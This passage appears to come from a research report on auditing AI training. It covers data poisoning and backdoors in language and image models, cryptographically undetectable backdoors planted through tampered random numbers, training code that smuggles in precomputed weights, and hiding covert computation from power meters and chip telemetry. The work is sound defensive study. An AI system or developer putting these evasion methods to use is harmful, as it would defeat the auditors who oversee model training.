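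This experiment is the clearest demonstration of a gradient signal. Every image was real and correctly labelled, yet the model learned a backdoor that none of them contained. The gradients matched only approximately, but Shumailov and colleagues found that the model picked up the backdoor over several batches even when some matches were poor. An auditor who approved the images and the training program without checking how the developer chose each batch would have missed the backdoor. However, the models were small image classifiers, and the attacker could choose each batch as training went along.

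Order also matters when the data is openly harmful. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that harmful examples planted a backdoor in a language model most effectively when spread evenly through fine-tuning. A random order therefore does not protect against examples that have their effect in any order, and the auditor still has to find them by inspection.

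### Seeds derived from the dataset

To fit data to a model's weights, a developer must know those weights. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to keep the developer from knowing them until the data is final. The method uses a hash, which is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash unpredictably.

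1. The developer calculates a hash of every item in the dataset.
2. It combines these hashes with a 32-bit number of its choice and hashes the result. This produces the seed.
3. Public random-number generators turn the seed into the model's starting weights and the order of the data.
4. The auditor repeats the calculation from the declared dataset and checks that it gives the same starting weights and order.

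With its own number, the developer can run several experiments on the same data. Choi and colleagues also provide a statistical test of whether training followed the declared order.

Under this scheme, anyone who changes the data to fit the starting weights also changes those weights. In the one-weight model, (2, 1) imitates (1, 2) only at w = 0. Suppose the hash sets the starting weight at 0.7, where (1, 2) gives a gradient of −1.3 and (2, 1) gives 0.8. The developer could look for an example that works at 0.7, but adding it to the dataset would change the hash and therefore the starting weight. The scheme also prevents attacks that depend on a carefully chosen data order, because any change to the data produces an unrelated order.

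A random start does not protect a model that reaches the same weights from any starting point. For example, training the one-weight model on (1, 2) always leads to w = 2. Choi and colleagues argue that most neural networks, however, have many equivalent solutions. Rearranging the units within a layer changes the weights but not the behaviour, and a layer of 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ arrangements. A developer would therefore be very unlikely to find a random start that leads to the exact weights it wants. The argument is informal, and it assumes that the equivalent solutions are far apart.

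The tutoring assistant is only partly protected this way. Its training starts from an existing model's weights, which the developer knows before choosing any data, so the hash can determine only the order of the training data. Fine-tuning may also change those weights so little that data fitted to them keeps much of its effect in any order.

### Data that would work in every run

The remaining gap, which Choi and colleagues acknowledge, is data that would produce a chosen gradient at almost any weights the model might have. A developer would not need to know the seed to make such data, but Choi and colleagues knew of no method for making it.

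The one-weight model suggests why such a dataset might be hard to make. The gradient is x²w − xy, so two examples have the same gradient at every w only if they agree on both x² and xy. The only other example that matches (1, 2) everywhere is (−1, −2), which teaches the same rule, that y is twice x. A large network might allow matches between data that look unrelated, but we can't tell from the one-weight model. Subliminal learning shows that a weaker effect of this kind exists, and it does not require anyone to choose the order of the data. Hashing the dataset also doesn't stop the teacher and student from sharing a base model.

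In case someone does find a method, Baker and colleagues suggest that an auditor could compare a sample of the gradients. Most gradients in ordinary training are not very similar to one another, so data that kept producing the same chosen gradient would make them unusually alike. They also suggest checking whether the sample matches the chosen gradient on average, since the data might imitate it only in that way.

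The check is best suited to detecting a strong, steady pull. It would probably miss one as weak as the pull that taught Kitkana and Arora's network to read digits. Averages are also hard to interpret, because even data with no hidden objective must move the model in some overall direction for the model to learn anything. The auditor would therefore need to know what is normal for that kind of data. Baker and colleagues propose the check but do not test it.

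Later work on data deletion found a related weakness in random ordering. In *zkUnlearner*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose that companies use publicly verifiable randomness to choose batches, so that they cannot pick convenient ones. This doesn't help if the dataset contains a "gradient replica" of the deleted item, such as a duplicate, because the replica has nearly the same effect as the deleted item in any batch. To address this, they suggest comparing the updates from the remaining data with those from the deleted item and flagging any that are too similar. The tutoring auditor could not make this comparison without the unapproved material, which they did not have.

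Limits on computing power could also make imitation harder. To forge each step, Thudi and colleagues had to calculate the gradients of many candidate batches. Baker and colleagues note that if an auditor can account for what a developer's chips are doing, the developer has less computing power to spare for such a search.

### Why reinforcement learning escapes the hash defence

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts. The tutor might write several explanations of why ice floats, a scoring program would rate them, and training would make the better-rated kinds more likely. Those explanations are training data, but they don't exist until the tutor writes them, and they depend on its current weights. The developer therefore can't hash the whole dataset before training starts and use that hash to set the order of the data. The developer also knows the current weights while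 the next data is still being generated.

Choi and colleagues say that their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning or other training in which the data isn't known in advance. But they extend it to data that arrives in large instalments by deriving a new seed from the hash of each one. Each instalment has to be large enough that the developer can't get the order it wants by trial and error. Ten items have only about 3.6 million possible orders, while a thousand have more than 10²⁵⁰⁰. Baker and colleagues note that fixed teaching sequences, such as easy lessons before hard ones, also limit how much of the order can be random.

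For reinforcement learning, Baker and colleagues suggest that the auditor check whether the process that produced the data favoured data fitted to the weights. For the tutor, the auditor would examine the questions it received, the program that scored its explanations and the rule for choosing which explanations to train on. The scoring program would need close examination even if no one were imitating gradients, because a program that scored one publisher's examples slightly higher could train the tutor to prefer them.

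## Backdoors that inspecting data and code would not reveal

A tutor with a backdoor could answer normally for months, then push one publisher's books at any pupil whose message includes a trigger, such as an odd phrase. Testers who never type the trigger won't see this behavior. Some backdoors come from the training data, so an inspector might find the examples that created them. Others come from elsewhere in training, and these bear on premise 3, which holds that once the data and code are approved, an unapproved objective has no other way to enter the model.

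### How few documents are enough

In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute measured how much poisoned data it takes to plant a simple backdoor (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. A backdoored model would write gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behave normally.

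The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 in models of every size, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

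The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to the tutor's case. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Whether the backdoor worked depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

Writing gibberish is a mild behaviour, which the researchers chose partly because they could measure it without further training. In its account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours, and that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that affect computer code or bypass safety measures. The researchers also did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In one experiment, the trigger made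 a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

### What a fixed count means for sampling

If 250 documents out of N are poisoned and an auditor reads k documents chosen at random, the chance of reading at least one poisoned document is about

1 − (1 − k/N)^250

The table applies this to three datasets. For the last two, it assumes that every document is as long as the average poisoned one, about 1,680 tokens.

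| Dataset | Number of items | Chance of finding a poisoned item by reading 10,000 | Items to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring pairs | 1 million | 92% | 12,000 |
| Text for a model with 600 million weights | 7 million | 30% | 85,000 |
| Text for a model with 13 billion weights | 155 million | 1.6% | 1.8 million |

For a 95% chance of detection, an auditor must always read about 1.2% of the dataset, so the auditor's work grows with the dataset while the attacker's stays the same. One person could read 12,000 tutoring pairs in about 100 hours, but would need more than 75 working years to read 1.8 million long documents at five minutes each.

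Software can scan everything, though, and should easily find these particular documents. Random tokens are hard to predict, so the predictability check that Baker and colleagues proposed would probably flag all 250. An AI inspector should also notice the poisoned fine-tuning examples, because they contained harmful answers.

Poisoned examples that read normally would be a bigger problem. Suppose 250 of the tutoring answers recommend one publisher, and the pupils' questions in those pairs all contain the same unusual phrase. No single pair would look wrong, and 250 recommendations in a million answers would hardly affect a count of publishers' names. An inspector would have to notice that the phrase and the publisher always occur together. The 2025 study did not test whether so few examples could teach this kind of backdoor.

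The training data may not contain the behaviour a model learns from it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs* cites a 2025 experiment by Bouaziz and colleagues, who taught a language model to give specific responses to specific prompts without including them in the training data. Similarly, Shumailov and colleagues planted a backdoor in an image model using only ordinary pictures.

Anthropic argues that poisoning is "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the dataset and the trained model. That is true of an outsider who plants web pages and hopes a company will collect them. A dishonest developer is in a stronger position because it can train a model, test the backdoor and revise the data before declaring anything.

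### Why data alone cannot lock a backdoor

A trigger can be a fixed phrase or any other rule that separates some inputs from others, such as a writing style or a combination of words. If the rule is broader than a fixed phrase, an attacker can keep writing new inputs that fit it as defenders block the old ones, so defenders need to recover the rule itself. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asks whether an attacker could use poisoned data to install a rule as hard to recover as a cryptographic key.

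Kaneko proves that this is impossible if the rule affects training only through the labels, meaning which examples get the attacker's response and which get a normal one. The model has to learn the rule from those examples, and a defender with equally many correctly labelled examples could learn it by running the same training. A rule too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to install.

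The defender's copy is as accurate as the backdoor itself. Suppose that the backdoor fails on a share ε₁ of triggers and fires by mistake on a share ε₀ of other inputs. The copy's error rate is then

ε₁ × P(trigger) + ε₀ × P(no trigger)

where P is the probability of each kind of input. If the backdoor makes few mistakes, so does the copy.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using two secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. The first rule depended on one secret position in the list. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models applied it with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85–93%. The second rule combined all 16 numbers in a way related to a hard cryptographic problem. The attacker's models memorised most of their training examples, but neither side did better than guessing on new lists. Kaneko also tried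 three published attacks, with triggers based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics, and the defender did about as well as the attacker each time.

An auditor would have difficulty getting the labelled examples. Kaneko's proof assumes that the defender already has a representative set, and Kaneko stresses that recovering a rule is different from detecting that a backdoor exists. The tutoring auditor has the poisoned pairs but doesn't know which of the million they are. In some cases the defender can get examples from the trained model. Kaneko used an existing method to search backdoored models for likely triggers. This gave the defender good enough examples when the trigger was a combination of up to eight phrases, but became unreliable at nine or ten. The search also relied on knowing what the backdoor made the model say.

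The proof does not cover several other ways to influence a model, such as writing to its weights directly, tampering with the random choices in training, or designing the training inputs around a secret key. According to Kaneko, every known backdoor with cryptographic protection is planted by some means other than the labels.

### Three theorems about undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change to it, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. The firm could then sell this service to applicants. The bank's accuracy tests would not detect the backdoor, because real applications almost never contain such a change by chance.

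The researchers define two levels of undetectability. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient tester can tell the model from an honestly trained one by sending it inputs and looking at its answers. It is white-box undetectable if this remains true even when the tester has the training data and a complete description of the model, including every weight. An efficient tester is one with limited computing time, as in Hopper and colleagues' definition of secure steganography.

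They then prove three results:

| Models covered | Undetectable to | Assumption | What the dishonest developer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Black-box testers | One-way functions exist | The finished model |
| Models built on random Fourier features | White-box testers | Certain lattice problems are hard | The random numbers |
| Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, a common type of unit | White-box testers | Sparse PCA, a problem of finding a faint pattern in noisy data, is hard | The random numbers |

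A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Finding a very short route between two of its points is a hard problem, and much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on problems like this.

The first result covers the most models but doesn't undermine premise 3. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Even a tester who can read the weights can't find an input that triggers the backdoor. But Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the added signature check from such a tester, and a developer who ran the approved training program would not have added it.

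### Honest data, honest code and tampered random numbers

The second result does threaten premise 3. Random Fourier features are a method from 2007 for training simple models cheaply. The model has two layers. The first uses random numbers to turn each input into a long list of features, and training never changes these numbers. The second layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

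prediction = sign of Σ wᵢ × φᵢ(x)

Here φᵢ(x) is the i-th feature of input x, and wᵢ is the weight that training gives it. A positive total might mean "approve the loan" and a negative one "refuse". The data determine only the weights, while the features depend on random numbers that the developer draws before training.

In the theorem, the dishonest developer trains on exactly the data the customer specified, follows the standard algorithm, and changes only how it draws the random numbers. No efficient test can distinguish these numbers from ordinary draws from a bell curve unless it can also solve the lattice problem. So an auditor could examine the data, the algorithm, the finished weights and the random numbers without finding anything wrong. A mathematical proof that the developer ran the right algorithm on the right data would not help unless it also covered how the developer drew the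 numbers.

This is a counterexample to premise 3, because the model has a backdoor even though neither the data nor the training algorithm was tampered with.

However, anyone who sees one altered input next to the original can use the backdoor without the key, by altering any other input in the same way. The backdoor may also give the key holder very little extra power. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work better than the ones the key provides.

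### Extending the result to deeper networks

Both white-box theorems from 2022 cover networks with a single hidden layer, while modern models have dozens. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) extended white-box undetectability to obfuscated deep networks. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. A company might use it to protect trade secrets or private training data.

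Kalavasis and colleagues' theorem allows any training method, as long as honest developers obfuscate their models too. It assumes the existence of one-way functions and of indistinguishability obfuscation, a very strong form of obfuscation. Cryptographers have proposed ways to achieve this, but Bogdanov and colleagues describe such constructions as far from practical. An auditor can also avoid the problem by asking for the unobfuscated model. Kalavasis and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone can plant white-box undetectable backdoors under every training procedure. Their version for language models also assumes a way to hide the trigger in ordinary text by steganography.

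The July 2026 paper by Bogdanov and colleagues doesn't need obfuscation, and its backdoor is also harder to detect. The 2022 theorems limit only efficient testers, whereas this one limits testers with unlimited computing power. Suppose that the network's first layer turns n numbers into a smaller set of m numbers. Then any test's rate of alarms for backdoored models can exceed its rate of false alarms for honest ones by at most about

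√(m/n)

leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. If the layer reduces a million numbers to a hundred, this is about one percentage point.

As in the random-features theorem, the developer changes only how it draws some random numbers, in this case the ones in the first layer. The key lets its holder take any input and find a very different one that the model treats as almost identical. This could cause false matches in a system that compares images, for example. Without the key, finding such a pair would require solving hard lattice problems.

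The theorem applies only if the network meets three conditions:

1. The first layer consists of random numbers that stay fixed throughout training, and it has fewer outputs than inputs.
2. In the rest of the network, small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output, and large changes to the input cause large ones.
3. The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as the brightness values of pixels.

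Bogdanov and colleagues built a small example using pictures of clothing. A simple classifier that used the network's output identified about 89% of the items correctly, compared with at most 84% for linear models, so a network can meet the conditions and still be useful. But the network's first layer reduced 784 numbers to 256, and the square root of 256/784 is 0.57, so the theorem guarantees very little at this size. The researchers leave exact figures for particular networks to future work. In separate tests on single layers, the key produced matches hundreds of millions of times closer than the best that three other algorithms found.

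### Testing the random-features backdoor

The 2022 paper contained proofs but no working program. In September 2026, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built the random-features version with ordinary scientific software, in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. Their backdoored model was correct 68.8% of the time, compared with 68.4% for a clean one. The real key reversed 87% of the backdoored model's predictions, or over 99% after they adjusted the settings. A fake key reversed about half, as expected by chance.

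They used six tests to look for differences between backdoored and clean models. Three examined the random numbers, for example by checking whether they followed a bell curve, and three compared the models' behaviour. None showed a significant difference, and neither did further comparisons that varied the size of the secret relative to the number of input features.

This is limited evidence of undetectability. To check that their tests weren't too weak, Collins and colleagues also compared two clean models, and again no test found a difference. That shows that the tests don't easily raise false alarms, but not that they could catch a backdoor. The models were also tiny, with at most 128 input features. Lattice problems become hard only as they get large, and the researchers say their results don't show that these sizes are cryptographically meaningful. A test designed for this backdoor might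 succeed where general-purpose ones failed.

Collins and colleagues did not try testers that choose each question based on earlier answers, and they did not check whether the backdoor survives further training. They suggest that someone who uses the backdoor could be caught another way, because each use makes the same change to an input. A bank that kept its loan applications might eventually notice the pattern, even if it found nothing wrong with the model.

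The experiment mainly shows that planting such a backdoor takes no special cryptographic tools. Whether anyone can detect it still depends on the theorem and its assumption about lattices.

### How far the theorems are from the tutor

No theorem covers a language model trained in the usual way. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the 2022 white-box proof needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, which a pre-trained model doesn't have. The theorem by Bogdanov and colleagues allows deep networks but requires the first layer to stay random, and a language model normally learns its first layer along with the rest.

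A language model trained from scratch starts from random numbers, but training changes almost all of them over many thousands of steps. Goldwasser and colleagues leave for further research whether a white-box undetectable backdoor could survive this. They proved that a developer can rebuild any network so that further training by gradient descent leaves it unchanged. But that involves redesigning the network, which an auditor who has approved its architecture should notice.

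Researchers have also written backdoors directly into the weights of language models so that no efficient search can find a trigger, although *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) says these backdoors are not fully undetectable to someone with full access to the model. A developer could not plant one by running the approved program on the approved pairs.

### Random numbers the developer does not control

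The simplest way to prevent tampering with random numbers is to stop the developer from choosing them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to do this. The auditor could supply the numbers, the developer could prove that it drew them properly, or several independent servers could generate them jointly, which works as long as at least one server is honest. Deriving seeds from the dataset, as Choi and colleagues proposed, would have a similar effect.

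Even an ordinary seed is a considerable obstacle, because an auditor who has it can regenerate all the random numbers. A 32-bit seed allows only a few billion sets of numbers, and a set designed around a secret key would almost certainly not be among them. The theorem is therefore most worrying when an auditor accepts a file of random numbers without asking how the developer produced it.

Goldwasser and colleagues see two drawbacks. The first is that, with the methods they had in mind, proving that a computation was correct took much more work than doing it. The second is that controlling the random numbers protects only a customer who knows exactly which algorithm to run and needs someone else's computers to run it. If the developer also provides the expertise, it can choose an algorithm or architecture that suits its purposes. The tutoring auditor is between these two cases, since the developer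 designs the program but the auditor examines it before approving it.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An auditor who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to remove it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The idea comes from older work on programs that correct their own mistakes. Suppose a calculator gives wrong answers to 15% of sums, scattered at random, and you need to know x + y. If you ask for that sum directly, it may be one of the 15%. Instead, you can pick a random number u and use the calculator three times, to work out x + u, then y − u, and then the sum of the two results. The u cancels out, leaving x + y. Each step is a random sum with a 15% chance of a wrong answer, so all three answers are right at least 55% of the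 time. If you repeat this with many random values of u and take the most common result, it will almost certainly be correct, even if you don't know which sums the calculator gets wrong.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues apply the same principle to models. They prove that it works when the true answers follow, at least approximately, one of a few mathematical patterns. In the simplest case, the true answer is a linear function of the input (a weighted sum of its features plus a constant). To check a suspicious input, the defender asks the model about many pairs of random points, each pair on a line with that input. The defender extrapolates from each pair's answers to predict the answer for the suspicious input, then takes the median prediction. The defender never uses the model's own answer to that input, so an attacker gains nothing by corrupting it.

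The corrected answer is less precise than the model's usual answers. For the corrected answer to be within δ of the truth, the model must be accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs, where n is the number of features. With 50 features, the model's error on those inputs must be a thousand times smaller than the error the defender will accept in the corrected answer. A second version of the method loses less precision but assumes that the errors in the true data are harmless noise. The researchers also have results for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes small decision trees.

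Randomised smoothing, a simpler defence, averages the model's answers over slightly altered copies of the input. The 2022 paper proved that this can neutralise a backdoor if the defender knows roughly how large a change the trigger makes. A developer who knows the defender's plans can get around it by using a larger change, or by corrupting the answers to every input near the target. The newer method avoids this problem by querying the model on inputs drawn from the whole range, where corrupted answers have to be rare for the model to pass an accuracy test.

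None of this works yet for a language model. A good explanation of why ice floats isn't a weighted sum of features of the question, and no known formula relates it to the answers to other, randomly chosen questions. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models. For now, a company that wants to remove a backdoor from a tutor without first finding it can train the tutor further on trusted data. The German-switching experiment suggests that this may only weaken the backdoor gradually.

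### Worst cases and likely cases

An impossibility theorem establishes that some backdoor defeats every efficient test, but not how likely an auditor is to encounter one. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game that is easier for the defender, because the attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger. If neither side has limits on computing power, defending against backdoors in a class of functions is exactly as hard as learning the class. With realistic limits, defending is easier than learning, but it becomes impossible for classes rich enough to allow obfuscation.

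Large neural networks can in principle represent obfuscated programs, so no defence can work against every function they could compute. An attacker who writes the weights directly might choose a function that can't be defended against. According to Kaneko's theorem, ordinary training on poisoned labels can't produce a backdoor protected in this way, because any backdoor it installs is also learnable. Goldwasser and colleagues similarly wrote in 2022 that known statistical defences suggest backdoors planted through data poisoning would probably be detectable.

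The best protected backdoors therefore require a developer to tamper with random numbers or weights, and they work in kinds of network that language models don't use. Researchers have also planted backdoors in language models by poisoning the training data. These backdoors lack the same protection, but they require very few poisoned examples and can still be hard to find for an auditor who doesn't know what to look for.

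### What remains of premise 3

If lattice problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, premise 3 is false as a general claim, because a developer can use approved data and an approved algorithm and still plant a backdoor through the random numbers. The premise becomes much more plausible if approval also covers the source of the random numbers and the starting weights. Nobody has shown or ruled out that tampered random numbers can plant a lasting backdoor in a language model trained from scratch.

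For the tutor, the starting weights are the larger gap in the audit. The general-purpose model it starts from may have learned from billions of documents that the tutoring auditor never saw. If 250 of those documents planted a backdoor, it could survive fine-tuning on a million clean pairs. Controlling the seed would not prevent this, so the auditor would also have to audit the earlier training or rely on tests of the finished model.

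The approved data does not carry the backdoor in either case, because the developer tampers with the random numbers or the starting weights and doesn't need to hide anything in the tutoring pairs. The backdoors in the theorems are also not hidden objectives. They let someone with the key control some of the model's outputs, but they don't give the model anything to pursue. A tutor with such a backdoor would behave exactly as declared until that person altered an input.

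## Whether a declared workload can contain another computation

A developer could also cheat in the job itself, without tampering with the data, the random numbers or the starting weights. The declared job might run in full while spare capacity on the same chips runs another computation. Or the declared job might only appear to run, and the tutor could end up with weights that the declared training did not produce.

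### Weights stored in the dataset

Baker and colleagues give the simplest example. A developer submits "training" code that skips the gradient update and instead overwrites the model's weights with precomputed values stored in the dataset. The tutor would learn nothing from the question-and-answer pairs and would have whatever objective was used to produce the stored weights.

Here the approved program contains a decoder that the auditor has let through by mistake. Re-running the program would only copy in the same weights again. Copying also takes far less computation than training, so the chips would be free for most of the time declared for the tutor.

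The size of the weights limits how well the developer can hide them. A tutor with eight billion weights, at two bytes each, is 16 gigabytes. At one hidden bit per token, the million answers can carry about 12 megabytes, less than a thousandth of the tutor's size. A full set of weights would therefore have to sit in the dataset more or less openly, where it would look like random numbers and fail the data checks. A small change to existing weights would need less room.

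Baker and colleagues' other example concerns the forward pass, the calculation that turns an input into predictions. The code for this calculation could switch to a safer model whenever a question is about safety. The tutor's weights might then match the declaration, but a different model would answer the auditor's test questions.

### Limiting training code to gradient descent

To prevent direct copying, Baker and colleagues suggest that the auditor accept only training code with the structure of gradient descent. The developer divides its program into a forward pass and loss function, a backward pass that calculates the gradient, and an update rule. The weights can change only like this:

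W(i+1) = W(i) + u(g1, …, gi)

gi = the gradient of L(f(W(i), X(i))) with respect to the weights

W(i) is the weights before step i, X(i) is the batch of data, f is the forward pass, L is the declared loss, and u is the update rule. In the simplest case, u multiplies the latest gradient by −η. It can also use earlier gradients, which allows for common refinements such as momentum, which carries over part of the previous steps. Baker and colleagues would also keep u simple, for instance by limiting it to 10,000 characters of code.

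The auditor connects the pieces itself and isolates each one so that it receives only the inputs it needs. The update rule receives gradients but has no access to the dataset, so it can't read stored weights from it. The auditor can also replace the developer's backward pass with one it knows is correct. With these measures, precomputed weights can't directly overwrite the model's weights and could influence the model only through true gradients of the declared loss.

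That leaves the loss function and the forward pass. A loss function could measure how far the model is from a set of target weights instead of measuring its errors on the tutoring answers. The gradients would be genuine and every step would have the permitted form, but training would lead to the target weights. Baker and colleagues mention this attack as a hypothetical and expect it to leave signs, such as gradients that are too similar to one another or a model that hasn't memorised the data it trained on most recently.

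The forward pass could still contain the model swap or an unrelated calculation. Isolation would make such a calculation less useful, because its result could leave the function only through the loss.

Fast training code may not divide neatly into these parts. Baker and colleagues therefore say that developers may need to submit two versions of the code, one arranged for inspection and one that runs at the original speed. The auditor would check that their outputs are similar enough. Because the chips run the fast version, the restriction protects the tutor only to the extent that this check detects differences between the two versions.

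### Proofs and code review

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property. For example, an auditor might ask for a proof that the update rule never reads the dataset. Baker and colleagues warn that formal verification could severely restrict how engineers write code and slow them down. A proof also covers only the property that somebody thought to state. If the auditor proved that the program follows the gradient of the declared loss, the proof would hold even if that loss pulled the model towards target weights. Formal verification is therefore better suited to a short update rule than to the forward pass, where most of the remaining risk is.

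An AI model could review the rest of the code. The program is much shorter than a million tutoring answers, and dividing it into parts shows the reviewer where to concentrate. Baker and colleagues also think finding malicious code is easier here, "perhaps much easier", than finding backdoors in general. A general search must consider every input that might activate a backdoor, while this auditor only needs to check whether the code misbehaves often on the declared data. However, in published tests, reviewers have missed malicious training code.

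### Adding up the work

Code review can't find a second job if the developer never submits its code. Compute accounting is meant to catch it. The auditor estimates how much work the chips did, or could have done, and checks how much of that work the declared jobs account for.

Baker and colleagues describe three versions. In one, the auditor counts the hours for which the chips were active and compares them with

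hours explained = declared operations / (top speed × utilisation)

An operation is a single addition or multiplication. Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that goes into the declared calculation. It ranges from below 1% to about 90%, and about 50% is common in training. If the auditor assumes 50% and the developer secretly reaches 60%, a sixth of the hours the auditor attributes to the declared work are free for other work. The auditor could assume 60% to be safe, but then an honest developer running at 50% couldn't account for a sixth of its hours. The other versions estimate the number of operations from measurements such as power use, or check that each hour's pattern of power use matches a declared job.

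The developer can also exaggerate the declared work. It could claim to have run the same job more often than it did, or declare queries whose answers it can predict with little computation. It could also pad the declared code with useless calculations and leave them out when it runs the job. Baker and colleagues consider padding the hardest of these to counter.

Suppose that a company declares a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and the auditor can account for 95% of the work its chips could have done in that budget. The other 5% is 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, uses the standard estimate that a model with N active weights needs about 2N operations to process a token. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, put the backward pass at about twice the forward pass,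 which makes about 6N operations per token for training. The unexplained 5% could then pay for any one of the following:

| Hidden job | Cost | What 5 × 10²⁴ operations would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Training an eight-billion-weight tutor on 100 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations | About a million tutors |
| Training a model with 100 billion active weights | 6 × 10¹¹ operations per token | Training on about 8 trillion tokens |
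| Answering queries with that larger model | 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token | About 25 trillion tokens |

Cankaya cites a figure of about two trillion tokens a day for OpenRouter, a service that passes users' queries to many models. The last row would cover about twelve days of OpenRouter's traffic.

A 5% gap therefore rules out a secret second run as large as the declared one, but it leaves room for a substantial model or an enormous number of small ones. Accounting of this kind could support a ban on undeclared frontier-scale training but not one on undeclared fine-tuning. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* likewise argues that totals, such as the number of operations used in training, are not enough to stop covert AI development.

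### How much work a power meter can miss

Auditors would struggle even to get the gap down to 5%. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used measurements of Nvidia's A100 chip to calculate how much hidden work a trusted power meter could miss.

The main problem is that the energy used per operation varies. Kimpson and colleagues measured from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on how many bits the chip uses for each number. For 16-bit numbers alone, the range was still 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, largely because some values take less energy to multiply than others. Because the auditor has to allow for the higher figure, a developer can run the declared job at the lower one and use the remaining energy for another computation.

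Let h be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared job uses. With 16-bit declared work, the energy reading allows hidden work of up to

h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26

as a share of the same capacity. The cheapest hidden operation costs 0.51 picojoules, and the 0.26 comes from uncertainty about the power the chip uses when idle. The hidden job also has to fit into the remaining time. If it uses 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast, the limit is

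2 × (1 − h)

When the declared job uses 42% of capacity, both limits are about 1.16. In the worst case, the meter can't rule out a hidden job with about 16% more operations than the chip could do in the declared format over the whole period.

This bound assumes that every uncertainty favours the developer at once, which may be impossible. But Kimpson and colleagues also carried out a real deception, hiding work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity in a run whose energy use matched that of an honest one.

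More information brings the upper bound down. Each row of this table keeps the conditions in the rows above it:

| What the auditor knows or assumes | Most hidden work the meter could miss, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The declared job really ran, in the declared number format | 116% |
| The energy cost of the declared job, from re-running it at the same clock speed | 34% |
| The hidden job resembles one of two measured language-model calculations | 7.1% |
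| The chip was warmed up and in use throughout | 5.9% |

The second row depends on knowing the clock speed, and no method for measuring it independently is ready for use. If the clock speed is unknown, re-running the job hardly helps and the bound stays near 100%. The third row relies on an assumption about what the cheater wants to compute. Even with every condition met, the bound is above the 5% in the example. Kimpson and colleagues also couldn't vary the clock speed, and they warn that a developer who could might hide more.

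### Recognising undeclared work

Power measurements may be more useful for identifying what kind of work a chip is doing. Rahman and Tajdari used the chips' own sensors, which report power, temperature, memory use and other readings once a second. Across nine models of Nvidia chip, their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training. Its accuracy was between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguises, which it had not seen before. The method needs protected sensors, because a developer who controls the chip could otherwise fake the readings.

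An external probe avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped one around the power cable of a single H200 chip. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training, query answering and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They then disguised training in four ways and tested the detector on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48–88% under the fourth, in which a developer makes small training updates between long stretches of answering queries. Adding a rule that detects the brief dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%.

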